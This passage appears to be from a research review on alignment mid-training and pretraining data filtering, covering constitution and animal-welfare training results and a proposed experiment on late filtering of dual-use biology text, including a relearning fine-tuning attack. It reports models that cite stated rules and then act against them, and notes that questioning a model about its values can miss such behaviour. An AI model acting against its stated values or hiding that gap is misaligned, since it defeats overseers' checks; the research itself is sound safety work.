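The post-training method mattered too. In a test with a newer Gemma model, the team replaced the supervised examples with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and receives a reward for choosing the right crew. After this training, the Charter model and the control differed by only 8 points when they answered without written reasoning. When the model reasoned in writing before answering, it often considered the Charter's criteria, sometimes quoting them word for word, and then picked the cheapest crew anyway.

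The change didn't show up in conversation either. When questioned, the GLM-4.5-Air models trained with and without the 2% of conflicting examples showed equal knowledge of the Charter and about the same preference for rules over profit, but they made nearly opposite choices in the task itself. Testing a model only with questions about its values could therefore fail to detect that an effect of mid-training had been lost.

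Baines and colleagues review other recent evidence and find it mixed. They cite *Teaching Claude why*, a May 2026 post from Anthropic, as a case in which mid-training on a constitution improved behaviour in new situations and the effects could persist through reinforcement learning. They also cite OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), which found that such effects tend to disappear when post-training teaches a model to reason.

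### Compassion for animals

Later training data can weaken the documents' effect even when it doesn't conflict with them. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, studied compassion for animals because ordinary safety training rarely covers it, so changes are easier to interpret. They had a language model write about 2,500 documents, such as institutional reports, that associate helpful and honest AI systems with concern for animal welfare. For comparison, they made a dataset of questions and compassionate answers.

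They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one on each dataset, by updating small added matrices instead of all the weights. They then trained both copies further on ordinary instruction data unrelated to animals. Their test has 26 open-ended questions, such as dilemmas in farming or wildlife management, and another language model grades the answers. The table gives the average scores.

| Ordinary examples after the animal data | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
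|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

A 36-point lead shrank to 6 points after 2,500 ordinary examples and almost disappeared after 5,000. The paper lists among its contributions that the gains survive conventional fine-tuning, but its abstract and these scores contradict that claim for the comparison between the two datasets.

The initial lead overstates the advantage of documents, because the document-trained model saw 5.12 million tokens about compassion and the question-and-answer model saw only 0.19 million. The gap later closed partly because forgetting lowered the first model's score and partly because the second model gained 11 points from data that never mentioned animals. That gain probably came from getting better at answering questions of this kind in general.

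Brazilek and Tidmarsh got a more favourable result with a different control, a model trained on documents about urban density that were produced in the same way. The animal-welfare model scored higher than this control on a separate set of 15 questions, mostly about compassion for people, and still did so after ordinary instruction tuning. Some of the change therefore seems to have lasted, although the pair report many comparisons without correcting for their number.

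Brazilek and Tidmarsh contrast the fading with Tice and colleagues' more durable results. They suggest that the order of training may explain the difference, since they added documents to a model that had already had instruction tuning. But their own data doesn't support this well. In another experiment, they started from the base version of Llama, as Tice and colleagues had started from base models, and ordinary fine-tuning still greatly reduced the compassion scores. The difference may also come from the amount of text. Tice and colleagues' late interventions used 500 million synthetic tokens, about 100 times as much text as Brazilek and Tidmarsh used, and updated all the weights.

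Reinforcement learning had the opposite effect to the one Baines and colleagues found. In the experiment with the base model, it left the compassion scores largely intact, while supervised fine-tuning did not. The rewards may explain the difference, because Brazilek and Tidmarsh rewarded general helpfulness, which is compatible with compassion, whereas Baines and colleagues rewarded performance on the task in which the two motivations competed.

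## How to compare final-phase and whole-run filtering directly

O'Brien and colleagues trained two of the four possible runs for biology. The other two would each need only a new final phase of 50 billion tokens. Researchers would continue training the unfiltered checkpoint on the filtered mixture to test final-phase filtering, and the filtered checkpoint on the unfiltered mixture to test the opposite case.

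The new runs would be directly comparable with the old ones. O'Brien and colleagues point out that their models have the same size and training settings and differ only in their data, so a difference in scores can be attributed to the filter, apart from random variation.

### What the published scores already predict

EleutherAI, the research organisation that trained the models, also tested the checkpoints from before the final phase. The scores are on its description page for the unfiltered model, *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*.

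| Filter in both phases | Cloze, before the final phase | Cloze, after | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.06% | 36.34% | 38.25% | 42.97% |
| Strict | 25.65% | 24.44% | 33.29% | 35.37% |

On the cloze test, nearly the whole gap between the two models existed before the final phase. The unfiltered model gained only 0.28 points during that phase, on a mixture with about 4.7 billion flagged tokens. Preventing that gain would close about 2% of the gap, so a late filter can have a larger effect only if the model also forgets some of what it already knew. The small net gain may include some forgetting, since the model could have relearned from the flagged text what it lost while training on the rest. Running the final phase without the flagged text would show how much the model forgets when it can't relearn the material.

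We can make a rough forecast by assuming that the filtered mixture would change the unfiltered checkpoint's scores by as much as it changed the filtered checkpoint's. The new model would then score 34.85% on the cloze test and 40.33% on multiple choice. Final-phase filtering would thus have 13% and 35% of the effect of whole-run filtering, with standard errors of about 23 and 43 percentage points, so neither share is distinguishable from zero. The assumption also leaves out most of the fading, because the filtered checkpoint had little knowledge of the subject to lose.

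### Weights, data and optimiser states

O'Brien and colleagues have released the weights of both checkpoints, the test questions and the unfiltered data for both phases (about 410 million documents for general pretraining and 89 million for the final phase). They withheld the filtered data as a precaution, so researchers would have to filter the final mixture again.

That requires the blocklist, but the paper includes only a random sample of 100 of its 6,178 terms. The team released its filtering code. If the full list isn't available with the code, researchers can rebuild it with the prompts in the paper's appendix and the dual-use biology papers, which they can apply to use. A rebuilt list should flag close to 9.36% of the documents in the final mixture. Even then it would differ somewhat from the original, so they should also repeat the final phase of the whole-run model with the new list.

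The optimiser states are less certain to be available. Adam, the optimiser used here, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and training can resume exactly only with both. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance Model Suite* describes a checkpoint format that includes these averages, and the collection has a repository in that format for each of the two starting checkpoints. However, the repository for the filtered checkpoint has no description, and EleutherAI says it is still uploading optimiser states, so researchers would need to check the files before planning around them.

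Missing states would be a minor problem. With the team's settings, the averages cover roughly the last 10 and 20 steps, and the learning rate takes about 119 steps to warm up at the start of the final phase, so new averages would form while the updates were still small. It matters more that every run starts in the same way, which could mean repeating the two existing final phases as well.

### Cost

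The usual estimate of training compute is six operations per weight per token. O'Brien and colleagues measured 8.32, mainly because they saved memory by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them. One final phase therefore takes

$$8.32 \times (6.86 \times 10^9) \times (5 \times 10^{10}) \approx 2.9 \times 10^{21}$$

operations, compared with 3.14 × 10²² for a full run, or about 9%. The team needed about 15,632 hours of computing on H100 chips for a full run, so a final phase should need about 1,420, or 11 hours on the 128 chips they used. At the $35,000 that Tice and colleagues give for a full run of similar models, it would cost about $3,200. The blocklist adds very little, since it only searches for strings and runs on ordinary processors.

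### The recovered share and its error

The main result would be the recovered share, $R$, the part of the whole-run effect that final-phase filtering achieves. Suppose the new model scored 35.0% on the cloze test. This number is invented, but the other two are the published scores:

$$R = \frac{36.34 - 35.0}{36.34 - 24.44} = \frac{1.34}{11.90} \approx 0.11$$

The test has only 1,076 questions, so a single result like this would give only a rough estimate of $R$. Each score near 36% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. If we treat the two models' answers as independent, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 2 points, or 0.17 of the gap. The 95% interval for $R$ would run from about −0.2 to 0.45, which includes no effect and nearly half of the full effect.

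Paired scoring reduces this error. Both models answer the same questions and share their first 500 billion tokens of training, so they should usually be right or wrong together. Only the questions on which they differ affect the comparison. If the unfiltered model alone is right on $b$ questions and the filtered model alone on $c$, out of $n$ in total, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

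Two independent models with these scores would differ on about 46% of the questions. If the real models differed on 20%, the standard error would fall to 1.4 points, or 0.11 of the gap, and at 10% it would be about 1 point. Researchers could probably gain more precision by comparing the probabilities the models assign to each correct answer, since these can change even when the highest-ranked answer stays the same.

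More questions would also reduce the error. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 from the abstracts of biology papers, and their appendix includes the prompt. Adding a similar set would reduce the error by more than a quarter if the filter has a similar effect on those questions.

Even with pairing, results vary by chance because each shuffle of the same text produces a slightly different model. A single pair of runs can't show how large this variation is, so researchers should repeat each final phase about three times with new shuffles, as Walsh and colleagues did for OLMo 2. If scores had a standard deviation of 1 point across repeats, shuffling alone would give a difference between single runs a standard error of 1.4 points, compared with 0.8 points for a difference between averages of three. The repeats would still share one general phase, so they wouldn't show how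 much the result depends on that phase.

With this precision, the experiment could distinguish an $R$ of 0.1 from one of 0.5, but not 0.10 (expected from the token count) from 0.16 (expected from the AdamW weighting). That would take more than 15,000 questions, even with paired scoring and 20% disagreement.

### Controls

The two new runs need controls, because a filter also changes how much other text the model trains on, and how often.

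| Control | Error it prevents | New training |
|---|---|---|
| The same learning-rate path in every final phase | Mistaking an effect of annealing for an effect of the filter | None |
| Random removal of the same amount of text | Mistaking the effect of losing any text for the loss of the subject | 50 billion tokens |
| The same replacement text | Attributing to the filter what the replacement taught the model | None |
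| A filtered window of equal length in mid-run | Attributing to late timing what any filter of that length would do | 325 billion tokens |

Filtering is best assessed by comparing finished models that went through the same training phases, because annealing alone can change scores a great deal. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, the final phase lowered the unfiltered model's score from 63.03% to 47.08% and the strictly filtered model's from 60.82% to 47.29%. Someone who looked only at the filtered model's scores before and after this phase might blame the filter for the drop.

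The random-removal control should remove the same number of tokens from each source as the filter does. About a third of the documents in the final mixture are short FLAN exercises, but the filter probably removes mostly academic papers. Without matching, the control would lose many exercises and few papers, and a difference in scores could come from the filtered model seeing less scientific writing or getting more test practice.

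Replacement text needs the same care. For the lenient filter in the final phase, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed text with documents that the blocklist had flagged and the classifier had then cleared, to keep the amount of science similar. For the strict filter, they repeated documents from the rest of the data. Harmless biology might help a model guess answers to harder questions in a way that repeated documents would not. The simplest solution is to set aside one pool of ordinary text and use it for both the filtered run and the random removal. *Different Data Ablations on Cooldown Annealing* reports that two mixtures with science text rewritten as questions and answers scored about two points above the control on science tests. That is more than the 1.34-point effect in the invented example, so a careless choice of replacement text could hide the filter's effect or be mistaken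 for it.

The mid-run window tests whether timing matters. Researchers would resume general pretraining at 225 billion tokens, apply the filter until 275 billion, then finish on unfiltered text with the ordinary final phase. The learning rate averages about 1.56 × 10⁻⁴ in this window and 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ in the final phase, so the updates would be similar in size. The filter would remove about 4.2 billion flagged tokens, compared with 4.7 billion for the late filter. If the late filter lowered the score much more than this one, the model's knowledge of the subject would depend on having trained on it recently.

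This control needs by far the most compute, at 59% of a full run. It is possible because EleutherAI published 101 checkpoints from general pretraining, about one for every 5 billion tokens, although the optimiser states may again be missing. Three final phases for each of the four combinations and for the random removal would make 15, and two of these already exist. The other 13 and the mid-run window would together take about 1.8 times the compute of a full run, or roughly $62,000 at the same price. A team with less money could start with the two missing combinations for about $6,400, then decide whether the controls are worth paying for.

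### What to measure

The cloze test should be the main measure of recall, because the model can't compare the options. Researchers should also use the multiple-choice version, before and after fine-tuning every model on harmless exercises in the same format. O'Brien and colleagues have released about 200,000 such exercises. To check general knowledge separately, researchers can use the team's division of MMLU into 53 topics unrelated to biology and a smaller set of school and college biology questions. A drop on only the biology questions would mean that the late filter had removed harmless biology too.

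Testing at several points in the final phase would show how the effect develops. EleutherAI saved 11 checkpoints from each existing final phase, and checkpoints from the new runs should come from the same steps. If the filtered model's score were still falling at the end, a longer final phase might lower it further. If the score dropped early and then stayed level, the change might come only from the switch to a new mixture.

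For relearning, the researchers can repeat the original attack, which took about 17 hours on two H200 chips. It fine-tunes a model for two passes over the dual-use biology papers, in batches of 16 sequences at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. They should test the models every few hundred steps and calculate $R$ each time. If $R$ fell from 0.3 before fine-tuning to close to zero after 200 steps, the late filter would have made the knowledge harder to access without removing much of it. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles without biology would be a clearer check, since a rise in the score could hardly come from newly learned biology. Because of Rosati and colleagues' objection, the researchers should also try several learning rates and fine-tuning methods.

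$R$ becomes unstable as the whole-run model catches up, because the denominator shrinks. The raw scores should therefore be published with it.

The released biology models have had no post-training and don't follow instructions, so the original experiment can't show whether a late filter's effect survives post-training. Researchers could give every model the same instruction tuning, using data screened with the same blocklist, and repeat the tests. They could also check whether the models answer open questions on the subject or say they don't know. A model that has learned to decline such questions may still have the knowledge, so this test can't replace the others.

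### The same design for text about AI

Tice and colleagues' models would allow a similar comparison for dispositions. The unfiltered and whole-run-filtered models already exist, so two more mid-training runs would complete the four combinations. The controls would be the same, except that the randomly removed documents should resemble the kinds of text that the team's AI blocklist removes, since many of those documents are technical or mention AI only in passing.

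Whole-run filtering lowered the misalignment rate on the article questions by 13.8 points. If each rate has a standard error of about two points, the difference between two rates has a standard error of about 2.8 points, or a fifth of that drop. A late filter would remove only 7% of the flagged text. If its effect were proportional, it would lower the rate by about 1 point, which is too little for a single pair of runs to detect. Paired scoring would help here too, because every model answers the same scenarios in the same formats.

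After post-training, the recovered share would be almost useless, because the gap between the existing models is then only 4.1 points without a system prompt, and the same error would be about 70% of that gap. The researchers should instead report the difference in misalignment rates, with its interval, and spend their budget on repeated runs.

A null result would be more convincing if the experiment also included a run that should produce an effect. Adding aligned documents during mid-training had a large effect, so a run with much less of this text could show how small a change the test can detect. Researchers should also add some short tasks in which the model has to act, at least after post-training.

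### What a short final phase cannot settle

These models have 6.9 billion weights, and O'Brien and colleagues trained them only until they reached 50% on the original WMDP-Bio test. Larger models may retain rare facts better after the text stops appearing in training, which would make late filtering less effective. They may also lose more when a subject is missing from the whole run, as Rathi and Radford found for medicine. $R$ could therefore change with model size even if a late filter removed the same amount of knowledge.

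A final phase of 100 billion tokens after 15 trillion would be less than 1% of the run, compared with 9% in this experiment, and the model would have trained on far more text about the subject before filtering began. This experiment also returns the learning rate to its original peak, whereas Reflection raised Beam's to only 5% of its peak. If filtering has a weak effect under these conditions, a strong effect is unlikely in a proportionally shorter final phase with a lower learning rate. Developers would need to repeat the test at a lower learning rate before relying on a strong effect found here.

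The result might not apply to other subjects either. Dual-use biology has a distinctive vocabulary and appears in a small share of documents, so a blocklist can find most of it. Knowledge of persuasion or computer security is spread through ordinary text and code, so a filter would miss more of it in every phase. The biology test also uses short questions to measure proxy knowledge, so even a recovered share close to 1 wouldn't show that a late-filtered model can't help with a dangerous project.
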